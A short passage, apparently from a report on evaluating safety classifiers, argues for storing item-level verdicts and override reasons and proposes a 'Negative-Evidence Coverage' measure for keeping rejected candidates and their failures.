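- the decision, who made it, and the reasons for any override.

Verdicts on individual items take little space to store and remain useful for years. If the policy changes, or reviewers find a wrong label, anyone can use the verdicts to recalculate every past comparison that included the affected items. The developer can also use them to compare two classifiers that were never tested against each other, provided that both scored the same items.

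Chen and colleagues give another reason to keep rejected candidates and the evidence against them. A system that records only its successes loses the failures and corrections that show where a method stops working. They propose a third measure, Negative-Evidence Coverage, the share of such cases that the developer keeps or consults when choosing an update. For a safety classifier, the most valuable cases may be the grave misses that got earlier candidates rejected. A team that has forgotten them could train the same weakness into a new classifier and, if the test items have since changed, promote that classifier.
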